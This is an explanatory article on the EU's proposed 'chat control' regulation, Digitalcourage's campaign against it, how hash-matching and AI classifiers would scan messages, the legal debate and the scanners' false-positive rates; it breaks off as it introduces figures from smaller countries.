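# padeluun and Digitalcourage on the EU chat control proposal and automated content scanning

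## What is chat control, and who are padeluun and Digitalcourage?

"Chat control" is critics' name for the automated scanning of private messages in the European Union for signs of child sexual abuse. The term mainly refers to the CSA Regulation, a law that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 11 May 2022. Under the proposal, a court or an independent authority could order a messaging, email or hosting service to search its users' content for abuse material (images and videos of child sexual abuse). An order could also cover grooming, in which an adult approaches a child, often by text, with the aim of sexual abuse. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the proposal, and they were still negotiating in early December 2026.

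Critics also use the name "chat control" for scanning under an older law, Regulation (EU) 2021/1232, known as the interim regulation. EU privacy rules protect the confidentiality of webmail, messengers and internet telephony, and the interim regulation temporarily exempts such services so that they can look for abuse material voluntarily, according to the European Parliament's *New legislation to fight child sexual abuse online*. The 2022 proposal would repeal the interim regulation and introduce compulsory orders.

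### padeluun and Digitalcourage

padeluun is the pseudonym of an artist and digital rights activist. In 1984 padeluun and the artist Rena Tangens started an art project called Art d'Ameublement, inspired by the composer Erik Satie, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Rena Tangens*. Three years later the two founded the association now called Digitalcourage in Bielefeld, in north-western Germany. In its transparency report, Digitalcourage (2025) listed padeluun as artistic director and Tangens as political managing director.

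The association was first called FoeBuD, an acronym that parodied the bureaucratic language of the state telecoms monopoly. It became Digitalcourage on 17 November 2012, according to European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2012), a Brussels-based organisation to which it belongs. Digitalcourage's *About Us* lists visits to the EU institutions, support for complaints at Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, and the German Big Brother Awards, negative prizes it has given since 2000 to companies, institutions and people who invade others' privacy. Since 2022 it has campaigned against chat control, objecting to scanning errors, the threat to encryption and the surveillance of people who are not under suspicion.

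### Why the Commission proposed a law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) begins with the scale of child sexual abuse. At least one child in five falls victim to sexual violence during childhood. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house to which US companies must report abuse they become aware of, received more than 21 million reports in 2020, over a million of them relating to EU countries, and about 29.4 million in 2021. One report can contain several files, and the 2021 reports included 85 million pictures and videos, according to the European Commission's press release *Fighting child sexual abuse* (2022). For 2022, the European Commission (2023) put the number of reports in the EU at 1.5 million and said that seven in ten came from online messages, which helps to explain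 why the proposed law covers private communication.

These figures count reports and files, not children, and the European Commission acknowledged that some reports turn out not to concern anything illegal under national law. Much of the material is also old. The Council of Europe's *Respecting human rights and the rule of law* reports that 60% of the web addresses that the INHOPE network's hotlines assessed in 2020 came from material they had assessed before. The Commission considers this recirculation a harm in itself, because victims live with the knowledge that strangers are still sharing images of their abuse.

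The Commission's main complaint was that voluntary scanning was uneven. Up to 95% of the reports in 2020 came from a single company, which the European Commission's *Turning the rising wave of child sexual abuse* identifies as Meta. Some of that imbalance presumably reflects Meta's size, but the Commission took it as a sign that other services were leaving abuse undetected. The Commission also wanted one set of rules for the whole internal market, because several member states had begun to write their own rules for providers. The treaty article on that market is the proposal's legal basis. The interim regulation, which permitted voluntary scanning, was also due to expire in August 2024.

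The Commission compared five options, starting with non-legislative measures, and chose the broadest, which was mandatory detection of known material, new material and grooming. It reasoned that known material may have circulated for years, so finding another copy does little for a child being abused now. New material can lead the police to ongoing abuse, and detecting grooming may stop abuse before it happens. The Commission therefore expected the most protection from the parts of the proposal that depend most on AI.

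Ylva Johansson, then the commissioner for home affairs, cited an investigation that began with one provider's report and led to the rescue of 146 children worldwide and the identification of more than 100 suspects across the EU. The case is good evidence that reports can save children, but it doesn't show whether compulsory scanning would produce more reports of that quality. More than 90 child rights organisations signed a letter supporting the law. In the Commission's 2021 consultation, police authorities and children's rights groups strongly supported detection duties, while privacy advocates and most individual respondents opposed them. A significant proportion of all replies came from individuals in Germany who addressed only encryption.

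### From risk assessment to police report

Under the European Commission's proposal, every provider of a messaging or hosting service offered in the EU, wherever the provider is based, must first assess the risk that people use the service to spread abuse material or groom children. The assessment must cover, among other things, whether adults can search for child users, contact them directly and send them pictures privately. The provider must then reduce the risk, for instance by changing the service's features or moderation. A messaging provider that finds a risk of grooming must also verify or estimate users' ages to identify children. Providers must report the results to a national Coordinating Authority and repeat the process at least every three years.

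If that authority believes that a significant risk remains, it can ask a court or an independent administrative authority for a detection order, a binding order to scan the service. It first sends a draft to the provider for comment and to a new EU agency, the EU Centre on Child Sexual Abuse, which has four weeks to give an opinion. The provider then submits a plan that sets out the technology it would use. The court or independent authority can issue the order only if it finds evidence of a significant risk and concludes that the reasons for the order outweigh the harm to everyone else's rights. The evidence must show that people have used the service, or a comparable one if it is new to the EU, for this kind of abuse "to an appreciable extent" in the past 12 months.

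The conditions become stricter with the intrusiveness of the search:

- An order for known material can last up to 24 months.
- An order for new material can also last up to 24 months, but in general only a service that already has an order for known material, and has sent in a significant number of reports under it, can receive one. Live-streaming of abuse is the exception.
- An order for grooming can last up to 12 months and covers only conversations in which at least one user is under 17. The provider must consult the data protection authority beforehand.

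The Commission calls these orders targeted because each specifies one service, one type of content and an end date. An order does not need to name a suspect. The court must limit it to part of a service if the risk is confined to that part, and the preamble mentions limiting orders to particular groups of users if those groups can be isolated. If they cannot, the scanner checks everybody's content. Critics call this untargeted scanning, and much of the later dispute is about which term is accurate.

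When a provider becomes aware of potential abuse, through the scanner or in any other way, it must promptly report it to the EU Centre. The report includes the pictures, videos or text concerned, identifying information about the users involved and location data such as an IP address. The Centre filters out reports that are "manifestly unfounded" and forwards all others to Europol, the EU's police agency, and to the national police. It doesn't have to establish that a picture shows abuse, and the full assessment falls to the national authorities. The user normally learns of the report within three months, unless the Centre tells the provider to stay silent for longer. Users can challenge the measures in court.

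The Centre, which the Commission wanted to place next to Europol in The Hague, also maintains the databases of "indicators", the digital identifiers that scanners look for. It builds these databases only from material and conversations that national authorities or courts have confirmed as abuse. Providers under an order must use these indicators, but they can choose their own scanning software or get it free from the Centre.

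### How the scanners work

Software detects known abuse material by hash matching. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file to serve as its fingerprint. CRIN's *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online* distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which identify only exact copies, from perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes, crops or rotates a picture and so can also identify altered copies. PhotoDNA, a widely used perceptual tool, turns each confirmed abuse image into a code of 144 digits and stores the code in a database. When a user shares a picture, the software computes its code and looks for a match in the database, a comparison that requires no AI.

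New material is not in any database, so detecting it relies on AI classifiers. A classifier is a machine-learning system that estimates whether an image or text belongs to a certain category. Developers train it on confirmed cases of abuse until it can pick out similar content. Existing tools for new material and grooming include Google's Content Safety API, Safer from the American child protection organisation Thorn, and Microsoft's Project Artemis.

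To detect grooming, the classifier searches the text of conversations for patterns common to earlier cases. The European Commission described this as generally the most intrusive of the three searches, because software has to go through private conversations, but argued that the technology looks only for known patterns and does not "understand" what people write. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023), the Parliament's research department, found that the technology for detecting known material is accurate, but that the technology for detecting new material and grooming is substantially less accurate.

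A father might send a holiday photo of his four-year-old in swimming trunks to the child's grandmother. If the service is under an order to detect known material, its software computes the photo's hash and searches the database for the same hash or a very close one. The father took the photo that morning and no authority has examined it, so the database holds no hash of it. The photo goes through unless its hash happens to be very close to that of an unrelated image in the database. The software doesn't analyse what the photo shows. It would also let through a picture of real abuse taken that morning, because the database would hold no hash of that picture either. The Commission wanted classifiers to detect such new material.

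Now suppose the service also has an order to detect new material. The classifier scores the photo, roughly by how strongly it resembles the abuse images in the training data, and compares the score with a threshold set by the operator. A small child with a lot of bare skin may well raise the score. If the score stays below the threshold, the grandmother receives the photo and nothing else happens. If it exceeds the threshold, the photo counts as potential abuse material. A lower threshold would therefore catch more real abuse but also flag more harmless beach photos. The proposal calls for a human check of conversations flagged as grooming, but for pictures it requires human intervention only "where necessary". Without such a check, the photo goes to the EU Centre with the father's details, and from there to the police unless the Centre's staff recognise the report as plainly unfounded.

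### Why encryption changes the method

In the example so far, the provider could see the photo, but it cannot on services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal. The father's phone scrambles the picture before sending it, and only the grandmother's phone has the key to unscramble it. A hash of the scrambled file would match nothing in the database, and a classifier would have no picture to score.

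The European Commission called end-to-end encryption "an important tool" for the security of communications, including children's, and left the choice of detection technology to the provider. But providers would have to carry out an order whatever technology their services use, so a provider could not refuse on the ground that it has no access to the messages. It would have to give up end-to-end encryption or scan content on the user's own device, where it is still readable, a method called client-side scanning. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other computer scientists and security experts, describes this method as the analysis of "data in the clear" on the device, which advocates offer as an alternative to weakening encryption or giving the police a key.

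In the example, the father's phone would run the hash comparison or the classifier before encrypting the photo. If nothing matched, the photo would travel as securely as before. If the scan found a match, the provider would need the photo itself, because a report to the EU Centre has to include the content. A photo meant only for the grandmother would then reach people outside the conversation. The European Parliamentary Research Service criticised the Commission for discussing the challenges of end-to-end encryption only to a limited extent when it defined the problem the law was meant to solve.

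## What do padeluun and Digitalcourage object to?

Digitalcourage and its allies object that chat control would search everyone's messages without grounds for suspicion, undermine encryption and hand surveillance to private companies, without protecting children any better. Most of these arguments come from the association and its partners. Signed statements by padeluun on chat control are scarce, and the campaigner Konstantin Macher usually spoke for Digitalcourage at protests and to the press.

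padeluun's clearest words on the underlying issue are older and concern data retention, the compulsory storage of records of who contacted whom and when. In March 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had just issued an interim decision that restricted investigators' access to these records but let the storage continue. padeluun told Steinke (2008), in *Bürostrukturen statt Barrikaden*, that the court had not yet answered the other complaint, which was the mass storage of citizens' data in advance. On this view the harm begins when the state collects data on people it doesn't suspect, whether or not an officer ever looks at it. The objection to chat control has the same form, although the two measures differ. Data retention keeps records about everyone, whereas a scanner goes through the content itself but need not keep what it doesn't flag.

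In the same interview, padeluun said that data retention moved so many people because it affected all of them, and that keeping such a movement alive partly meant simplifying things. The campaign against chat control has also simplified things, sometimes inaccurately. padeluun's most recent contribution on surveillance is "The Total Account", a poem for the BigBrotherAwards (2026). It is about how separate cameras, laws and databases add up to an infrastructure of control, rather than about message scanning in particular.

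### The alliance's call of October 2022

Digitalcourage coordinates the German alliance "Chatkontrolle STOPPEN!" ("Stop chat control!") with Digitale Gesellschaft, another digital rights association, and the Chaos Computer Club, a hacker association. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Protest gegen Chatkontrolle verbreitet sich europaweit* (2022) announced a parallel European campaign, "Stop Scanning Me", by EDRi and 13 other organisations. The alliance made its case in Digitalcourage's *Chatkontrolle STOPPEN!*, a one-page call whose 23 initial signatories included Reporters Without Borders, the German Informatics Society, an association of lawyers, and MOGiS, which describes itself as a voice for people affected by abuse.

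The call's main charge is that the law is directed against the entire EU population. It also warns that the law would undermine end-to-end encryption and thereby press freedom and freedom of assembly, which depend on confidential communication.

Another complaint is that the Commission shifts responsibility onto private companies and forces them to build an opaque infrastructure that nobody can control democratically. This is partly right. Public bodies would control the orders and the databases, but the provider would choose the software and run the search. Outsiders could hardly check what the software was looking for, because a database of abuse images cannot be opened to the public and nobody can tell from a list of hashes what the pictures show.

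The alliance also wrote that authorities would decide which apps people can install, which overstates the proposal. The Commission's proposal would require app stores to make reasonable efforts to keep children away from apps with a significant risk of grooming. This could affect adults indirectly, because stores would have to find out which users are children, but the proposal gives no authority a general power over what adults install.

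The call then mentions people who depend on confidentiality, including doctors, lawyers, journalists and their sources, clergy, trade unionists and political protesters. The German Bar Association shared this concern and, like Digitalcourage, signed *Statement to EU countries* (2023), an appeal to governments published by the Committee to Protect Journalists. How much confidentiality these groups would lose depends on the type of order. Under an order for known images, a contract or a whistleblower's tip would match nothing in the database. A grooming order is more serious because software searches the text, but it covers only conversations with at least one user under 17, so it threatens a youth counsellor more than a company with trade secrets.

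This makes the alliance's point about victims one of its better ones. It argued that young people could no longer communicate safely and that victims of sexual violence would lose an important way to seek confidential help. A teenager who describes an abuser's messages to a counsellor may well use the phrases that a grooming classifier is designed to detect. Fear of having their messages read could also silence some victims, even if no scanner ever flagged them. Nearly 15 years ago, a survivor who writes as That Privacy Guy told the story of the abuse, which led to convictions for the abuse of the author and more than 20 other boys. The survivor credits privacy, confidential communication and encryption for this. One case cannot show how many victims would stay silent, but it shows that confidentiality, which can hide abusers, can also help to convict them.

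The call also predicts countless false reports by error-prone AI, which would draw innocent people into investigations and tie up the police.

### A scanner that flags everyone

Digitalcourage has tried to show the public what automated message scanning would involve. In June 2023 the alliance protested in Berlin outside a conference of interior ministers that Commissioner Johansson was attending. According to Digitalcourage's *Protest against chat control*, someone cut open a yellow mailbox with an angle grinder, and a Pirate Party politician read aloud from the letters inside, including a start-up's trade secrets and the name and address of a whistleblower. Digitalcourage also brought an "analog prototype" of chat control, which flagged everyone as a potential suspect, including Tobias Bacherle, a Green member of the Bundestag who put a phone on it.

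Two months later Macher and Jakob Schubert, a volunteer with a background in mechatronics, gave a talk at the Chaos Communication Camp, a hackers' gathering, about building such a scanner. The abstract of Digitalcourage's *Chatkontrolle ex Machina* (2023) describes a small machine that scans and evaluates the content stored on a smartphone. The builders wanted to answer people who find the technology too abstract to worry about and say they have nothing to hide. They invited audience members to have their phones checked for illegal material at the end of the talk.

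The prototype at the protest correctly showed that a scanner on a phone would search the phones of people whom nobody suspects. But it did not distinguish between being searched and being flagged, whereas a real scanner would search everyone and flag only some. EDRi's *The Stop Scanning Me movement organised a mass protest in Berlin* repeated the error by writing that Bacherle was "falsely flagged" just like all people in the EU. The mailbox is misleading in a similar way, because under the Commission's proposal no one would read out letters that the software had not flagged. The legal dispute depends on whether a search by software alone already violates privacy.

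### Does scanning on the phone break encryption?

The Commission responds to the encryption objection by saying that providers can scan without breaking encryption. Mullvad's *The European Commission does not understand what is written* complained that Johansson said this repeatedly in interviews. Mullvad sells a privacy service and firmly opposes the law, but its account of the claim fits the Commission's decision to leave the choice of technology to providers. The legal scholar Tuchtfeld (2022) concluded that an encrypted messenger could comply only through client-side scanning.

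Johansson is right in the narrow sense that client-side scanning leaves the encryption itself untouched. Unless the scanner flags a message, anyone who taps the network or breaks into the provider's servers still sees only scrambled data. Client-side scanning is also less dangerous than giving the authorities a master key, since anyone who stole that key could open everybody's messages.

People use end-to-end encryption so that only the sender and the recipient learn what a message contains. With client-side scanning, software controlled by someone else checks each message and can disclose its contents to others. Spam filters and virus scanners also examine content on a device, but they normally do so on the owner's behalf and don't report the owner to the authorities. The alliance's 2025 letter to Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt, the *Appell zum Schutz von Verschlüsselung für die Gesellschaft*,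 describes this as a loss of control over what people share with whom, and of basic trust in their own devices. Digitalcourage, a coordinator of the alliance in 2022, is not among the letter's 22 co-signing organisations.

The fullest technical case against client-side scanning, *Bugs in our Pockets*, appeared in 2021, before the Commission's proposal. Apple had just announced a plan to check photos on iPhones before they went to its cloud storage. The phone would compare photos only with hashes that child protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied, and Apple could view the matches only once an account had passed a threshold of about 30. Despite these safeguards, the paper considers the approach unsafe. It describes client-side scanning as bulk interception, automated and spread over everyone's devices, and argues that it would create new points of attack for criminals,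 hostile states and even people close to the user, such as a controlling partner.

The scientists also warned that governments could widen the search. Suppose the father from the earlier example sends the grandmother a photo of a protest leaflet. His phone computes the photo's hash and finds no match. If someone later adds that hash to the database, the same software will flag the same photo, and neither of them can tell from the app that anything has changed. Adding an entry to a hash list or training a classifier on new data is enough to widen the search, and only law and policy prevent this.

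How much protection the law offers is debatable. The Commission's proposal admits only confirmed abuse to the databases, so legislators would have to amend the regulation publicly before anyone could lawfully search for leaflets, and courts could review the amendment. This is a real barrier in a functioning democracy, but a weaker one against a government that controls its courts, and it would not stop an attacker who tampers with the list. The alliance's warning is therefore strongest as a claim about what the infrastructure would make possible, since the proposal does not provide for a wider search.

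Critics add that scanning would miss the people it is meant to catch. JKU (2023), the university in Linz, Austria, published an open letter whose signatories expected criminals to move to messengers that ignore the law. They argued that criminals could easily install apps from outside the official store, and that offenders who meet children on a popular platform would quickly lure them to a service beyond the law's reach. In the 2025 letter, the alliance added that criminals can encrypt a file themselves before sending it, so a scanner in the messenger can't recognise it.

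These routes exist, but not every offender would take them. Providers already submit many reports from services that scan openly, so many people who share abuse material evidently don't hide it. The argument is stronger when it concerns whom scanning would affect, because careful offenders would leave the scanned services while ordinary users would stay. Ordinary users might also have fewer secure services to choose from. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind Signal, called the plan a "mass surveillance free-for-all" in October 2025, and Signal had announced that it would leave Germany if chat control were introduced.

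The question was still open in December 2026. On 1 December, Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party member of the European Parliament and one of the law's most persistent opponents, wrote that governments planned to approve a mandate the next day under which scanning would become compulsory in future, "even on encrypted messengers". Breyer (2026) posted this on Digitalcourage's social network server but does not speak for the association.

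### Is it mass surveillance in the eyes of the law?

EU law allows some searches of private messages. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private communications in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8, and Article 52 permits limits on both. A limit must have a basis in law, be necessary and proportionate, and leave the "essence" of the right intact. No aim, including the protection of children, can justify a measure that destroys that essence.

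The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, that a law violates the essence of privacy if it gives authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications. Much therefore depends on whether a scanner gives them such access. The Commission's defence is that it does not, because a court or independent authority sets the limits of each order and investigators see only what providers report. Johansson also defended the law by the gravity of the crime. When the Dutch group Bits of Freedom gave her its own Big Brother Award in 2022, she replied that the scale and severity of child sexual abuse demanded action, according to the unofficial transcript in data.coop's *Ylva Johansson won the Big Brother Award 2022!*

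In an opinion of April 2023, the Council's own legal service saw a serious risk that the Court would find the essence of the right violated, because the software would have to scan the communications of everyone using the service. It also doubted that the orders were proportionate, since they would cover people without even an indirect link to a crime. The opinion carries weight because these lawyers advise the governments that were negotiating the law. In the 2025 letter, the alliance counted it among the "countless" opinions confirming that chat control was incompatible with fundamental rights. That overstates the opinion, because the lawyers warned of a serious risk and did not claim to know how the Court would rule.

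Other official bodies have taken similar positions. Digitale Gesellschaft reported in 2022 that the Bundestag's research service considered the proposal incompatible with EU law. The data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein called the plan "disproportionate and indiscriminate mass surveillance" in the headline of a notice listed in *Themen in Oktober 2023* (2023). The UN human rights commissioner advised all states against searching for files without suspicion, according to netzpolitik.org's *Schutz der Privatsphäre*.

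The Court's rulings on data retention give the critics another argument. In 2022 it rejected a later version of the German law that padeluun had fought, because the law required general and indiscriminate storage of communications records. If the state may not store everyone's records to fight serious crime, it seems hard to justify searching everyone's messages, which reveal more. Supporters can reply that the Court has accepted the general storage of IP addresses for a limited time, partly because an address may be the only lead in a case of online child abuse. But an IP address reveals far less than a conversation, so the exception may not cover message scanning.

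In the 2025 letter, the alliance also cited the German constitutional rights to the secrecy of telecommunications and to the confidentiality and integrity of one's own computer systems. The Federal Constitutional Court established the second right in February 2008, in a ruling on a state law that let a domestic intelligence agency secretly hack computers. A few weeks later, padeluun told Steinke that the technical and legal hurdles in that ruling made such hacking practically impossible. This second right fits client-side scanning well because the search takes place on the user's own phone. But German constitutional rights have limited force against an EU regulation, which generally takes precedence over national law, so the Charter is likely to matter more.

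On balance, the critics have the better legal argument against an order that covers all private messages on a large messenger. Their case is weaker against an order limited to one part of a service where abuse is common, which the Commission's proposal would also permit. The Court can rule on this only once there is a law to review. Voluntary scanning faces a similar challenge. Rath (2026) reported in *Streit um Chatkontrolle* that an almost forgotten lawsuit against the untargeted scanning of unencrypted messages might now succeed.

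### Child protection groups on both sides

Child protection organisations disagree about the law, although supporters often present the dispute as one between children's safety and adults' privacy. The letter by more than 90 child rights organisations shows strong support for the law in that field. But the alliance's 2025 letter cites the Kinderschutzbund, Germany's child protection association, which told a Bundestag committee in 2023 that such an intrusion into everyone's rights, including those of victims, would not be an effective way to protect children. MOGiS signed both the 2022 call and the alliance's 2025 letter. The alliance also cites a survey of 8,000 people aged 13 to 18 in 13 European countries, two thirds of whom rejected chat control. The survey is weaker evidence than the position of an association that works with children, because answers depend heavily on how the question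 describes the law.

Digitalcourage and the alliance want money and attention to go elsewhere. In 2022 they asked for targeted measures, prevention and support for victims. At the Berlin protest they called for youth and social work, lessons for children and parents on using digital media safely, and more resources for targeted police investigations. The 2025 letter calls for more investigators and stronger child protection institutions.

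Few supporters of scanning would oppose these alternatives, and the EU could pay for them and still require scanning. The two sides differ over where investigations should begin. A targeted investigation needs a suspect, and in many cases the police have one only because a provider's scanner flagged a picture. The alliance replies that mass scanning would overload investigators with false reports and keep them from targeted work. In its call and letter, the alliance does not estimate what the alternatives would cost or how many abused children they would reach. Whether the alternatives would do more than scanning depends largely on how many of the scanners' reports are useful to the police.

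## How often would the scanners be wrong?

Digitalcourage and its partners predicted "countless" false reports in their 2022 call but gave no number, and padeluun does not appear to have given one either. The alliance's best-known figures come from the Chaos Computer Club. In *Stellungnahme an den Ausschuss für Digitales zur CSA-Verordnung (“Chatkontrolle”)*, a statement to a Bundestag committee, Eickstädt (2023) assumed that an image classifier is wrong in 1% of cases, which would produce 10,000 false reports per million scanned pictures. For text, Eickstädt put the error rate at 5 to 10%. With about 10 billion messages a day in the EU, up to a billion chats would be wrongly disclosed.

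The figure for text is hard to defend. The paper Eickstädt's footnote cites for the error rate is about extremist online forums, not grooming, and a grooming order would cover only conversations with a user under 17. Providers could not run a scanner that raised a billion alarms a day, so they would raise the threshold until the number was manageable, and the software would then miss more grooming.

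### Two meanings of "99.9% accurate"

A company that calls its scanner "99.9% accurate" could mean that the scanner wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless pictures, which is its false-positive rate. The company could also mean that 99.9% of the pictures the scanner flags really are abuse material, which is its precision. When abuse material is rare, a scanner can have a very low false-positive rate and still have very low precision.

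Suppose people send 1 billion images, one in a million is illegal (1,000 in total), and a classifier finds 90% of the illegal ones. The table shows the results of these illustrative inputs for two false-positive rates.

| | False-positive rate of 0.1% | False-positive rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal images flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless images flagged | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000 |
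| Precision | about 0.09% | about 47% |

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier would flag more than 1,000 harmless pictures, such as the father's beach photo, for every picture of real abuse. For 99.9% of its flags on the same images to be correct, it could flag only about one harmless picture in a billion.

The assumption of one in a million is plausible. The European Commission's *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parlament und den Rat* (2025), its latest evaluation of the interim regulation, contains figures from Microsoft and LinkedIn. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified more than 26,000 as abuse material, or about 2.7 in a million. LinkedIn scanned more than 24 million images and videos from the EU in the same year and found one. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have produced about 9.6 million false alarms on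 Microsoft's 9.6 billion items.

Both companies' figures cover only what they found, so the true share of abuse material is probably higher. The share also varies a lot between services. Meta found 1.5 million items linked to EU users in 2024 but did not disclose how many it had scanned. The same classifier would be more precise on a service where abuse material is common than on one where it is rare.

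### Where the Commission's accuracy claims come from

In the 2025 evaluation, the Commission put the accuracy of classifiers for new material at "significantly above 90%". Its example was Thorn's classifier, which Thorn says can be set to a precision of 99%, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Thorn sells the tool and published the figure in May 2021, a year before the Commission proposed the law. The Commission cited no independent test of it.

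A precision of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% are different measures, and they occur together only in a collection where roughly one picture in ten shows abuse. If 100 of 1,000 pictures were illegal, a classifier that found 90 of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other 900 would raise about one false alarm, which gives a precision of 99%. A test collection may well contain this proportion of illegal pictures, but people's private messages don't.

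For grooming, the Commission used "accuracy" in two more senses. It reported 87% for Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, meaning that human moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 conversations the software had flagged (precision). It also cited a 2025 meta-analysis in *Scientific Reports* by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, in which machine-learning methods reached an accuracy of up to 92%. This second figure is the share of all decisions that are correct, which is of little use for rare crimes because software that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate in the example above.

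The Commission's claim about hash matching is much stronger. It put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. The figure comes from testimony that Hany Farid, who helped develop the tool, gave to a US House committee in 2019. The testimony is not recent and Farid is not a neutral source, but critics also accept that the method works well. Eickstädt called it very reliable in principle. However, the figure covers only accidental matches, and Eickstädt warned that an attacker can alter a harmless picture so that it matches an entry in the database.

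### What the providers measured

The interim regulation required providers to report their errors. Five sent data for 2023 and 2024, and three of them reported error rates above zero, according to the Commission's evaluation:

| Provider | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
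| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items on which Meta took action and later reversed it after an appeal |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Conversations flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |

LinkedIn reported no errors, but it had found only three images in two years. Microsoft considered its data insufficient to calculate a rate.

Google's figures correspond to a precision of about 99%, which supports the claim that hash matching rarely goes wrong. They don't contradict the figure of 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, because Google divided its errors by the number of items flagged, not the number scanned. Some of Google's errors may have been correct matches to pictures that should never have been in the database. Such errors are presumably one reason several providers check the quality of their hashes.

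Meta's rate is a minimum, because it includes only mistakes that users appealed against. In 2023 users appealed against action on about 254,500 items, and Meta reversed its decision on 4.6% of them. Wrongly accused users are probably more likely to appeal than users who did share abuse material. If so, and if Meta decided the appeals correctly, its true error rate for 2023 was between 0.3% and 4.6%, or between 11,600 and about 160,000 items.

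Only Yubo's figures in the evaluation isolate the detection of new material and grooming, the tasks that depend most on AI. Between one in eight and one in five alarms was false. This precision is far higher than the 0.09% in the worked example, and it shows that a classifier can be useful where the offence is fairly common. Yubo's users are young and often talk to strangers. The same software would probably be much less precise on a messenger that people mostly use to write to family and colleagues. The evaluation doesn't show how much grooming Yubo's software missed.

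### False reports at the Irish police

The alliance's main evidence in 2022 came from Ireland. In a press release with Digitalcourage, Digitale Gesellschaft cited an analysis of Irish cases by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and concluded that the Commission's accuracy rates could not be true. In EDRi's written evidence to the Bundestag, *Schriftliche Antworten auf Fragen des Bundestages im Vorfeld der Anhörung*, Jakubowska (2023) wrote that at least 10% of the reports of abuse material received by the Irish police were false. Hundreds of reports concerned lawful behaviour, such as adults consensually exchanging intimate pictures, or families playing on the beach or in the bath. The police confirmed that these people were innocent but kept their data.

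This is good evidence that harmless family photos reach the police, but weaker evidence against the Commission's figures, because the 10% is a share of reports, not of scanned pictures. As the worked example shows, a scanner with a false-positive rate of one in a million could easily produce that share. The Irish data conflict with a precision of 99% only if the reports came from a classifier set to that level, and neither text establishes which tools produced them. Jakubowska also expected the true share to be far higher than 10%, but gave no figure.

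### Half of the German reports are not relevant

The German numbers are larger. In 2024 the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from the American clearing house for abuse reports. Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law, according to BMI, BKA und UBSKM (2025), a joint press release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse. The other 99,375, or 48%, were not. In 2023 there were 89,336 relevant reports, according to a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag (2025), out of 180,287, so slightly more than half were irrelevant.

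A report can be irrelevant in Germany even if the software worked correctly, because laws differ between countries, so the 48% is not the scanners' error rate. Jakubowska noted that six EU countries allow teenagers above a certain age to share intimate pictures of themselves by consent, and Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives do not concern crimes under Swedish law. Some reports also come from user complaints rather than scanners. The clearing house checks providers' reports before forwarding them, as the BKA explained in its report for 2023, so at least some of the obvious machine errors should be gone before the reports reach Germany.

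The 48% can also leave out errors. If a moderator looks at the father's beach photo and dismisses the alarm, the photo never appears in police statistics, although a stranger has seen it. The German figures therefore can't be used to determine how often the software is wrong.

According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA staff had to sort out about 270 irrelevant reports a day in 2024, and the number of reports already overwhelms them. This supports the alliance's warning about the burden on the police, whatever the cause of the irrelevant reports.

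Generative AI is adding to the work of investigators, who often cannot tell whether a picture shows a real child. The American clearing house received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before. Patzig (2026) reported in *KI treibt Jugendporno-Fallzahlen auf Rekordhöhe* that BKA investigators warned of AI as a risk factor in July 2026, when cases of sexual material involving teenagers reached a record. Only classifiers can detect newly generated pictures.

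### Can human reviewers catch the errors?

Supporters of scanning reply that people check what the software flags. All five providers told the Commission that they use human review, and in 2023 Google had staff look at every possible new abuse picture before reporting it. The providers' error rates cover only the software, so fewer false alarms should have reached the authorities than the table suggests. The Commission concluded that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm what the software flags.

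Large-scale review is possible. If a reviewer needed 10 seconds per picture, checking the million false alarms in the worked example would take about 2,800 hours. If the billion images were one day's traffic, the provider would need about 350 full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford. Review could spare the police most of the million false reports.

Human review would still intrude on users' privacy, because reviewers would have to look at a million harmless private pictures. Many of these would presumably show naked or half-dressed people, since a classifier is likely to confuse such pictures with abuse. Eickstädt made this objection in 2023. Whether a person reviews the pictures at all also depends partly on the provider, because the Commission's proposal does not always require it.

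Mistakes can harm people even if the police drop the case. Eickstädt cited a father who lost access to his Google accounts after being wrongly suspected, and wrote that providers often keep accounts blocked or take a long time to restore them. In 2024 Google received 216 complaints from EU users about suspended accounts and restored 19 of the accounts. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other 197 complaints were justified.

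### How many investigations begin with a report?

Supporters' most important argument is that reports lead the police to offenders and children they would otherwise not find. The BDK, the German detectives' union, argues that the decisive leads come from private channels such as messengers, email and cloud storage. The 2025 Bundestag paper also attributes a considerable part of the crimes the police solve to providers' reports.

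BKA president Holger Münch said that in 2024 the BKA passed on cases to the state authorities about 16,000 times from roughly 205,000 reports, and that 75% of leads produced a suspect, heise online reported. One case can combine several reports about the same person, so the other 189,000 reports weren't necessarily useless. It is unclear whether the 75% refers to the 16,000 cases or to a larger group of reports. In September 2026, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues from the far-right AfD submitted a parliamentary question, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (2026), asking the government how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. The BKA's published totals don't show this.

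Some smaller countries publish more. These figures are from the Commission's evaluation:

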